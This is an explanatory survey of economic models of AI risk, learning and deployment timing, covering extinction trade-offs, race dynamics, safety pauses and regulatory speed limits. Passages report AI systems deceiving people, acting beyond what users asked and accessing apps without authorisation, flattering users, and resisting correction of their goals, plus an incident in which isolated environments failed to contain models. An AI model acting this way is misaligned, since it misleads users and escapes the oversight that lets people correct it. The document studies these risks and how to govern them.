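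Even wide use of AI teaches society little if nobody collects the evidence. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that reports from individual users can reveal harms, but that someone has to combine the reports before anyone can act on them. In Gans's model, discovery follows automatically from use. Suppose instead that the planner had only a 30% chance of noticing harm at full use, and a proportionately lower chance at lower levels of use. In the irreversible example with μ = 26%, the best level of use, a, would then fall from 0.47 to 0. Better reporting is therefore partly a substitute for wider use as a way to discover harm.

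Gans's assumption best fits harms that depend on how many people use AI. Gans gives the example of generative AI in education, which may make it harder to assess students and so reduce their motivation, but may also give them new ways to learn. A trial with a few students in each school would not show how teachers and classmates respond once everyone uses it.

Wide use in one place can sometimes provide the same information. A school district could let all its students use a chatbot while other districts wait. This is harder for effects on jobs or misinformation, because workers and news move between places.

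Harms of this kind may also be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it is clear that they harm learning. If so, Gans's strongest argument for rapid adoption does not apply to some of the harms that are least likely to appear without wide use, because it assumes that society can stop using the technology. The irreversible case is a better guide to these harms. In that case, expecting to learn can justify either more or less use now, depending on how likely the harm already seems.

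## What changes when the danger is extinction?

In the models so far, someone is always there to make the later choice, b. Nobody makes a choice after extinction, so whatever we expect to learn helps only if we survive long enough to use it.

Suppose that exposure today brings a benefit of 0.011 and a 1% risk of extinction, and that later life is worth 1. The expected loss is 0.01, so the exposure is just worthwhile. Now suppose society expects research to let survivors make better choices, which raises the value of later life to 1.2. Extinction would then destroy more value, so the expected loss rises to 0.012 and the exposure is no longer worthwhile.

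Epstein's condition gives the same answer. The best later payoff is convex in the belief p, and a risk of extinction takes away a share of that payoff, so the gain from more exposure is concave in p. Learning can therefore never raise the best level of exposure, a. This assumes that the news arrives with time and doesn't concern the risk society is taking today. If the news and today's risk depend on the same unknown, the answer can reverse, as it did in the earlier example of a good that might kill people.

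Extinction also limits what people can learn from experience. Suppose a technology is equally likely to carry no risk or a 20% risk of extinction each year. Surviving a year lowers the probability that it is risky from 50% to 44%, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Gans's planner can use AI, discover harm and then stop only if the harm is survivable. When the danger is extinction, people have to learn about it from tests, weaker systems or near misses.

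### Taking a small risk to learn about a large one

Some of those tests may require a system that is itself dangerous. Suppose the status quo is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0. A company can build a near-final AI system, which carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and has no benefit of its own. The company can then launch the system fully, which carries a risk that is equally likely to be 2% or 50%.

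Suppose first that a successful launch is worth 1.3. If the company will learn nothing, it faces the average launch risk of 26%, so launching is worth 0.74 × 1.3 = 0.96. This is less than the status quo is worth, so the company shouldn't launch and has no reason to build.

If building reveals the launch risk, the company can choose to launch only when that risk is 2%. Launching is then worth 0.98 × 1.3 = 1.27, and keeping the status quo is worth 1, for an average of 1.14. After allowing for the 2% risk of building, the plan is worth 1.11. This is more than the status quo is worth, so expecting to learn justifies taking the risk of building now.

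Now suppose success is worth 1.4 and the system already exists. Launching at once is worth 0.74 × 1.4 = 1.04, so a company that expects to learn nothing should launch. But waiting to learn the risk is worth (0.98 × 1.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.19, so in this case expecting to learn favours delay.

| Value of success | Best plan without learning | Best plan if building reveals the launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.06 | Do not build | Do not build |
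| 1.06 to 1.38 | Do not build | Build, then launch only if the risk is 2% |
| 1.38 to 2 | Build and launch | Build, then launch only if the risk is 2% |
| Above 2 | Build and launch | Build and launch whatever the risk |

Whether to build depends on how risky building is and how much the company learns from it. If success is worth 1.3, building is worthwhile only if the risk of building is below about 12%. If that risk is 2% but the company learns only the result of a test, building is worthwhile only if the test identifies the launch risk correctly at least 63% of the time.

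For building first to be the better choice, the company must also need the system to learn the launch risk. If outside research would reveal that risk without the system, waiting for the research would be worth 1.12, slightly more than building first, because the company would take the 2% risk of building only if it was going to launch.

### Growth against a known risk of extinction

The best-known economic models of AI and extinction leave out learning. They treat the risk as known and calculate how much of it economic growth could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024), a society can run advanced AI for some number of years, *a*. Consumption grows by 10% in each of those years, and each year carries the same risk of extinction, *x*. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount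 forever.

Society should keep running the AI as long as

growth per year > x × value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts this multiple at about 6 for the United States today, based on a value of $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000. The multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when it reaches 10.

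| Relative risk aversion | Best a if x is 1% | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Best a if x is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With relative risk aversion of 1, doubling the yearly risk changes the best choice from forty years of AI to none. Nobody knows the risk to within a factor of two, and Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations. A society in this position would have a lot to gain from learning which is right.

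We can add that to the model. Suppose relative risk aversion is 1 and x is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. A society that will learn nothing should run the AI for about 7.5 years. If it will soon learn x and loses nothing by waiting, the best a falls to 0. It should wait, then run the AI for 40 years if x is 1% and not at all if x is 2%.

Suppose instead that society can learn x only by running the AI for a year, and that it thinks there is an 80% chance that x is 2%. Running the AI would never be worthwhile if society couldn't learn from it, but a trial year is, because society can stop if x proves to be 2%. The trial is worthwhile as long as there is at least a 3% chance that x is 1%. If relative risk aversion is 2, long periods of growth are worth much less, so that chance has to be at least 24%.

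Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2, faster growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling when relative risk aversion is greater than 1. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be 29%, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

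Permanent adoption, like developing the wild site, leaves nothing to decide later. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 8%. The average, 4.5%, is below Jones's limit of 4.9%, so a society that won't learn more should adopt. A society that will soon learn the risk should wait, and adopt only if the risk turns out to be 1%.

### When nobody can take back control

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people. They expect the fastest growth only if AI takes over the main decisions, after which people can no longer interfere. If the AI's goals are compatible with human welfare, the economy might grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If not, humanity might go extinct, either immediately or later.

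They calculate what a planner acting for society would accept. The table uses 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year. The last column assumes that AI is certain to cause extinction eventually.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
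| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The drop from 45% to 0.28% depends heavily on how they value life. They assume that life at a subsistence level of consumption is no better than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With relative risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure instead, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. With relative risk aversion of 1, the same change raises it only from 45% to 59%.

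In this model, learning helps only if it happens before the takeover. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI's goals are harmful, and the highest chance the planner should accept is 0.28%. Without a test, the planner should not go ahead. Now suppose a test passes every safe system and catches four out of five harmful ones. A pass lowers the chance of harmful goals to 0.2%, so the planner should go ahead. If the chance were 0.2% to begin with, the planner would go ahead if no test were available, but should wait for one if the delay does little harm, because waiting would triple the expected gain from AI.

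An option to stop after the takeover would matter more. With relative risk aversion of 1.5, the planner should reject an AI that will cause extinction in fifty years. But if people could discover the problem and safely regain control in time, they could enjoy decades of rapid growth and survive. Growiec and Prettner call an AI "corrigible" if it would correct its goals in light of new information. They expect a powerful AI to resist such changes by default.

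### Moving fast, then pausing

In the two-step example, it can make sense to build quickly and then delay the launch. Bostrom (2026) recommends this combination in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and calls it "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence goes well, it will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternatives are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as

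(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%.

He then lets society wait while safety work lowers the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting one more year saves the people who would have died in a launch now but not in a launch next year. It costs the lives of people who die of other causes during the year and would have survived the launch. Launching is best once the risk has fallen to

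(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate today, 2.5%, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 0.07%, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The table applies this formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk is 20% today | Best wait if the risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
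| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. They are short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done.

In another model, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AI becomes capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, society should pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists. Sometimes society should also speed up the stage before that, to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

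Bostrom's conclusion depends on several assumptions that one could reject:

- **Only existing people count.** Extinction would also prevent future generations from living. Bostrom leaves them for later work, and notes that very long delays could be best from a perspective that includes them.
- **People value distant years as much as near ones.** With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% even without discounting.
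- **AI is dangerous only when launched.** In the basic model, building the system and holding it back carry no risk of extinction. The two-step example shows that building to learn can stop being worthwhile if this risk is large.
- **No other medical breakthrough is coming.** If people could expect to live much longer without superintelligence, waiting would cost less, and the best delay could be much longer.

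The best launch date also differs between people. Someone old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than someone young and healthy. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

Bostrom also does not treat his results as policy advice. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful organisations, a temporary ban might become permanent, or computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more sudden.

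### Finding out the danger or reducing it

In Bostrom's basic timing model, society knows the launch risk and waits for researchers to lower it. This differs from what the rest of the literature calls anticipated learning. Finding out how dangerous AI is changes our belief p but not the severity x, while learning how to make AI safer lowers x.

The difference between learning the risk and reducing it matters most when no result would change what we do. If success is worth 3 in the two-step example, launching is better than the status quo even at a 50% risk. Learning the risk first therefore adds nothing, and the launch is worth 2.22 with or without it. But research that halved both possible risks would raise the launch's value to 2.61, even if the company would never cancel the launch.

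Bostrom separates the two kinds of learning in one of his models. When the system becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers work to reduce this risk and run a new test each time they lower it by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

If we leave aside the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50% to 20%, and a second lowers it to 12%. A failure on the first test raises it from 50% to 80%. The best launch date then depends on the results, so society should launch early if the system keeps passing and continue the safety work if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing makes society better off, sometimes by shortening the expected wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

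Making AI safer can take money as well as time. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates the amount worth spending. US policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the main example, spending can eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. In most of the scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP, even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions mainly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

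A pause can be harder to justify. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds a six-month pause to Jones's growth model and assumes it lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of Houlden's cases, the pause makes society worse off because it delays rapid growth. It helps only if extra consumption stays valuable as people grow richer, and if either society cares a lot about the distant future or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

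### Does going slower make AI safer?

The effect of slowing down depends on whether the danger comes from the time people spend with a dangerous system or from each step to a more capable one. Suppose AI development takes ten steps, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and every month carries a further 1% risk. At one step a month, the total risk is about 18%. At one step every two months, it is about 26%, because society faces the same ten steps but twice as many months.

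The models above do not separate risk per year from risk per unit of progress. In Jones's first model, each year of AI brings the same growth, so the two are equivalent. In Bostrom's basic model, all the risk from AI comes from one step, the launch.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both kinds of risk. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which, like extinction, would end people's ability to correct the mistake. An AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and safety research. The monthly risk is

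(risk from the current model + risk per step × speed of progress) × share of risk that safety research has not removed.

Gan calls the first two parts state hazard and step hazard. Going slower without learning anything adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. In one scenario, a rule cuts the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which lengthens development from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

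A pause can lower the risk even if the company learns nothing from it. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The early model poses little danger during the pause, and the company's computing power keeps growing, so the company later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that faster progress does not make each step riskier. From about month 13 on, the current model is dangerous enough that starting a 12-month pause raises the total risk.

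State hazard also makes waiting for information risky. In the two-step example with success worth 1.4, the company should wait to learn the launch risk only if the risk of holding the system in the meantime is below about 13%.

### Safety research now or later

Gan derives a simple condition for pausing to do safety research, assuming that the company later repeats the development path it would have followed anyway. A short pause lowers the chance of catastrophe if

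share of later risk removed per month × risk still ahead > monthly risk while paused.

In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. The monthly risks add up to 1.39, which gives a survival chance of e^(−1.39), or 25%. Pausing for a month of research at the start removes about 8.3% of that total, or 0.114, while the current model adds only 0.002 during the pause. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By month 16 of 18, a month's pause is no longer worthwhile, because the current model has become dangerous and little later risk remains to reduce.

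This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late, so Gan also compares two dates for the same pause. The later date is better only if its extra protection afterwards outweighs the protection that society gives up in the meantime, plus any increase in risk during the pause. The later pause could be more protective because research on a stronger model may achieve more, or because knowledge from an early model may not apply to later ones.

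The next table shows Gan's results for a 12-month pause in which the company moves all its capability research to safety. Without the pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
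| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where it lowers the risk by just three points. Bostrom's case for a late pause therefore needs stronger support than the claim that researchers learn faster from a near-final system. If early findings still apply to that system, starting early protects society for longer.

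Gan also asks what a regulator could promise before knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 5% and to delay each stage of development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. Under one policy, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

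Both promises hold under this policy if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's main estimate. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Under the main estimate, it is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If productivity might be below 57% of the main estimate, no policy can guarantee both promises.

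These figures are based on judgements rather than measurements. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, but Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgements, that strict regulation would lower the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

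Evidence about that productivity could shorten the pause. If the regulator could rule out anything below the main estimate, the policy of this type with the smallest loss to customers, 4.1% of five-year services, would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start. That policy and the 12-month one begin identically, so a regulator who expected to learn during the first few months how well the research was working could start the pause now and decide later how long to continue it.

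## What if rivals are racing, or bad news would not be acted on?

So far, we have assumed a single decision-maker that acts on whatever it learns, so information could never make it worse off. But an AI company has rivals that will react to the same news, and pressure to launch may lead it to go ahead despite a bad test result. Either problem can change how expecting to learn affects today's choice.

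### When countries learn and then react to each other

*Uncertainty, learning and international environmental policy coordination* (Ulph and Maddison, 1997) studies two countries that emit greenhouse gases and may learn how much warming will harm each of them. Perfect information never makes the countries worse off if they cooperate, but it does if each pursues its own interests and the correlation between their damages is below a critical level.

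Suppose, for example, that each country gains e − e²/2 from emitting e. Its damage is its own severity times half the square of total emissions. Each country's severity is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5.

| What the countries learn | Emissions without cooperation | Average payoff without cooperation | Average payoff with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 each | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Severity, always the same in both | 0.5 each if mild, 0.25 each if severe | 0.078 | 0.119 |
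| Severity, always opposite | 0.667 if mild, 0 if severe | 0 | 0.100 |

In the last row, the country that learns its damage is mild doubles its emissions, and the other stops emitting. Total emissions and average damage stay the same. But the countries lose some of the benefits of emitting, because the units one gives up are worth more than the units the other adds. A country can't avoid this loss by ignoring the news, since the other will still act on it. In this example, information does harm if the correlation is below about 0.42.

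Ulph and Maddison also built an empirical model that separates the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from the rest of the world. Without cooperation, perfect information made the OECD worse off if its damages tended to be high when damages elsewhere were low.

Rivalry can also change how learning affects today's emissions. Suppose each country also emits in an earlier period, damage depends on the total from both periods, and severity is 0.1 or 0.3, low enough that neither country would want to remove gas later. Without learning, each country emits 0.607 in the first period. Expecting to learn raises this to 0.628 if both countries always have the same severity, but lowers it to 0.593 if one always has high severity when the other has low. Each country emits more in the first period partly because the other will respond by emitting less later. When severities are opposite, that response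 is weakest when a country's own severity is high, because the other country has learned that its severity is low.

### When firms race to deploy, or wait for each other

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Deploying a system reveals whether it is safe. Testing catches an unsafe system only some of the time but never flags a safe one. Because AI companies build on similar methods, each firm also learns something about its own system when the other deploys. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

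The table gives two examples in which the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period from the whole market. An unsafe one costs 1 in liability, after which the firm withdraws it. Firms that deploy together split the profit or the cost.

| | Unsafe with 55% chance, perfect test, first firm keeps 80% | Unsafe with 60% chance, test catches 75%, first firm keeps 60% |
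|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now | 0.175 each | 0.100 each |
| One deploys now | 0.260 for that firm, 0.090 for the other | 0.040 for that firm, 0.160 for the other |
| Both wait | 0.225 each | 0.069 each |

In the first example, the two firms would do better if both waited for the test. But each earns more by deploying now, whatever the other does, so both deploy. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

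A single owner of both firms would deploy at once if there were no test, for an expected profit of 0.35, but would wait if there were a perfect test, for an expected profit of 0.45. Expecting to learn therefore makes a single owner more cautious, as in the classic case, but does not affect the competing firms, which deploy now either way.

The race depends on how much the first firm to deploy gains. If that firm kept 70% of the market instead of 80%, each firm would deploy now only if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this version of the race to the fear of missing out. If the first firm kept only 60%, both would wait.

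In the second example, the firms are too cautious for their own good. They would earn more if both deployed now, but each prefers to let the other take the risk and reveal whether the technology is safe, so neither deploys and both rely on a less informative test.

Choi and colleagues find that society is still best off if neither firm deploys early, provided the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally. They suggest raising firms' liability and reducing the advantage of being first, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download.

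These results assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. If they couldn't, they would lose the main benefit of learning from their own early deployments.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. The winner takes a prize V and pays a cost I to deploy. The system is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss C, no matter which of them deployed it. Each player compares two payoffs:

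- deploying first: sV − (1 − s)C − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − s)C

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out. A player deploys whenever sV is greater than I, however large C is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. This region grows with C, because a larger C makes deployment worse overall without making either player less willing to race.

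Such a race can remove any reason to wait for information. Suppose the prize is 4, deploying costs 1, catastrophe costs each developer 10, and the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 20% or 50%. A developer with no rival expects to gain 0.2 from deploying if the risk is 20% and to lose 4 if it is 50%. If it can learn the risk by waiting, it should wait and deploy only if the risk is 20%. A developer in Tan's race deploys at either risk, so learning the risk would not change its decision.

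The most important assumption is that if one player holds back, the other will deploy immediately with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival would hold back too, waiting would avoid the catastrophe, and C would matter again. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that this model describes players who have not yet started to race.

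Tan also does not calculate the value of the option to wait, leaving that to later research. Tan derives the thresholds for deployment by comparing the two payoffs at a single moment, and so largely assumes that competition destroys the value of waiting.

The loss no longer cancels out if the players think their systems differ in safety. With C at 10, a player who believes its own system is 80% safe and its rival's is 70% safe gains an extra 1 from deploying first. This offsets the whole cost of deploying, so the player would race for almost any prize. By the same formula, a player who learns that its rival's system is safer has a reason to hold back.

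Sharing the prize would also reduce the incentive to race. If the risk is 20% and the loser receives 40% of the prize, a player will deploy only when the players' combined expected benefit is positive.

A race can be harmful in expectation without this cancellation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the market is larger than a critical size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. In the model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

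### When bad news might not stop the launch

Even a company without rivals can fail to act on bad news. In the earlier two-step example, building a near-final system carried a 2% risk of catastrophe and revealed whether the risk from launching it would be 2% or 50%. With success worth 1.3 and the status quo worth 1, building was justified because the company would cancel the launch if the risk was 50%.

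Let q be the chance that a bad finding does stop the launch. Launching at a 50% risk is worth 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, so building is now worth

0.98 × [½ × 1.274 + ½ × (q + (1 − q) × 0.65)] = 0.943 + 0.1715q.

This is greater than 1 only if q is above about 33%. Below that, the company should not build, even though the test is perfect. The next table shows how the minimum q changes.

| Value of success | Building risk of 2% | Building risk of 5% | Building risk of 10% |
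|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 92% | Never justified | Never justified |
| 1.2 | 66% | 82% | Never justified |
| 1.3 | 33% | 52% | 85% |
| 1.4 | Any q | 11% | 50% |

A low q has the same effect as a test that often misses danger. If the test catches half of the dangerous cases and the company acts on 60% of its warnings, the company stops only 30% of dangerous launches. That is too few to justify building when success is worth 1.3, even with a building risk of 2%.

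The case for delay also weakens. When success was worth 1.4 and the system already existed, waiting to learn the risk was worth 0.15 more than launching at once. If a bad finding would stop the launch only with probability q, waiting is worth 0.15q more. A delay that reduces the payoff by 0.05 is then worthwhile only if q is above a third.

The company's interests may also differ from society's. If it values success at more than 2, it will prefer to launch even at a 50% risk. Society might value success at only 1.3 and be willing to let the company build if the company would stop after bad news. But this company has no wish to stop, so q is zero and its promise to decide after the test should not reassure anyone.

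### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a regulator should control such a developer. Their model combines Acemoglu and Lensman's learning by waiting with Gans's learning by doing. The developer can expand a technology but never shrink it. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and either cares less than society about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn or exactly how its interests differ from society's.

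Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit:

1. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology at each date if it controlled the technology itself, using the evidence it has.
2. It sets that level as a cap. The developer can do anything below the cap without paying a tax.
3. As evidence arrives, through use or the passage of time, the regulator decides how much further to raise the cap.

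They prove that no system of caps, taxes and subsidies guarantees society a better result than the speed limit does. The developer might know no more than the regulator, and then the regulator can't do better than the path it would choose itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path is worth. The harder part of the proof shows that society never gets less than this under the speed limit. The developer is less worried about harm than society is, so if it has a reason to stay below the limit, society gains at least as much from the restraint.

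Suppose that, in a single period, each unit of use is worth 1 to society if a technology is safe and −4 if it is harmful, but the developer bears only half of the harm. Society should allow use if the chance of harm is below 20%, while the developer wants to go ahead if it is below 33%. If the regulator's evidence puts the chance at 15%, the regulator allows full use, with an expected benefit to society of 0.25 per unit.

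- The developer might run a private test that moves the chance to 5% or 45%. It would then stop after bad news, and society's expected benefit would rise to 0.56.
- If the test moves the chance to 5% or 25%, with equal probability, the developer will go ahead either way. Society gets the 0.25 that the regulator expected.

If the regulator's own evidence had put the chance at 25%, the regulator would have banned use even if the developer was willing to continue. If the regulator can enforce the cap, q is effectively 1 for bad news that the regulator sees, but not for news that only the developer sees. Requiring developers to disclose test results could therefore make the cap much more useful.

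Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that a regulator would never later want to replace. Some other rules offer the same guarantee by rewarding a developer for expanding up to the cap. But a regulator would later want to remove that reward, because without it the developer would be more likely to stop when it privately learned of a danger. With the speed limit, a regulator doesn't have to commit in advance, because at each date it would choose that date's cap anyway.

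This solves only part of the commitment problem. It assumes that the regulator still cares about society's welfare, and it would not protect the rule from political pressure or a government that wanted to win a race. The model also has only one developer. The proof allows for uncertainty about what the developer knows, but a regulator that misjudges its own evidence could still set the cap too high.

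### Do AI companies act on bad results?

In the clearest recent case, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

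This shows that a bad result can stop a valuable launch, so q is not always zero. But in the two-step example it concerns only the second step, because OpenAI had already built the model and taken whatever risk that involved. Withholding a model from customers doesn't stop a company from using it internally or training the next one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

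Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably also cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A company willing to withhold an upgrade might still release the first system that would give it a decisive lead.

OpenAI had responded differently when its *Path to Astra* concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. This could be sensible if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, but it shows that a bad finding can change how a company launches a model without stopping the launch.

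Companies sometimes act on bad news only after release. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o although some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users too much. Acting late did limited damage because OpenAI could undo the release.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities as signs of growing risk.

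This is stronger evidence of restraint than a withheld release, and it counts against Tan's prediction that limited disasters will not slow the race. But the pause was temporary, and it followed an incident rather than a warning from a test. Anthropic's delay of its next model followed no specific incident, so it is weak evidence of how the company responds to bad news.

We can't calculate q from these cases, because a company that ignores a bad result has little reason to announce it. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Choi and colleagues quote the resignation letter of a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". One person's account doesn't show how often such pressure changes a decision, but it describes cases that a list of withheld releases would miss.

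Outsiders can also slow a release. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Like a speed limit, this restricts how quickly use can grow, but it would be adaptive only if the pace depended on what was learned from the early customers.

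According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. It proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. A shared rule could raise q by reducing what a company loses when it stops, but the proposal doesn't yet specify the thresholds or what a developer would have to do to pass.
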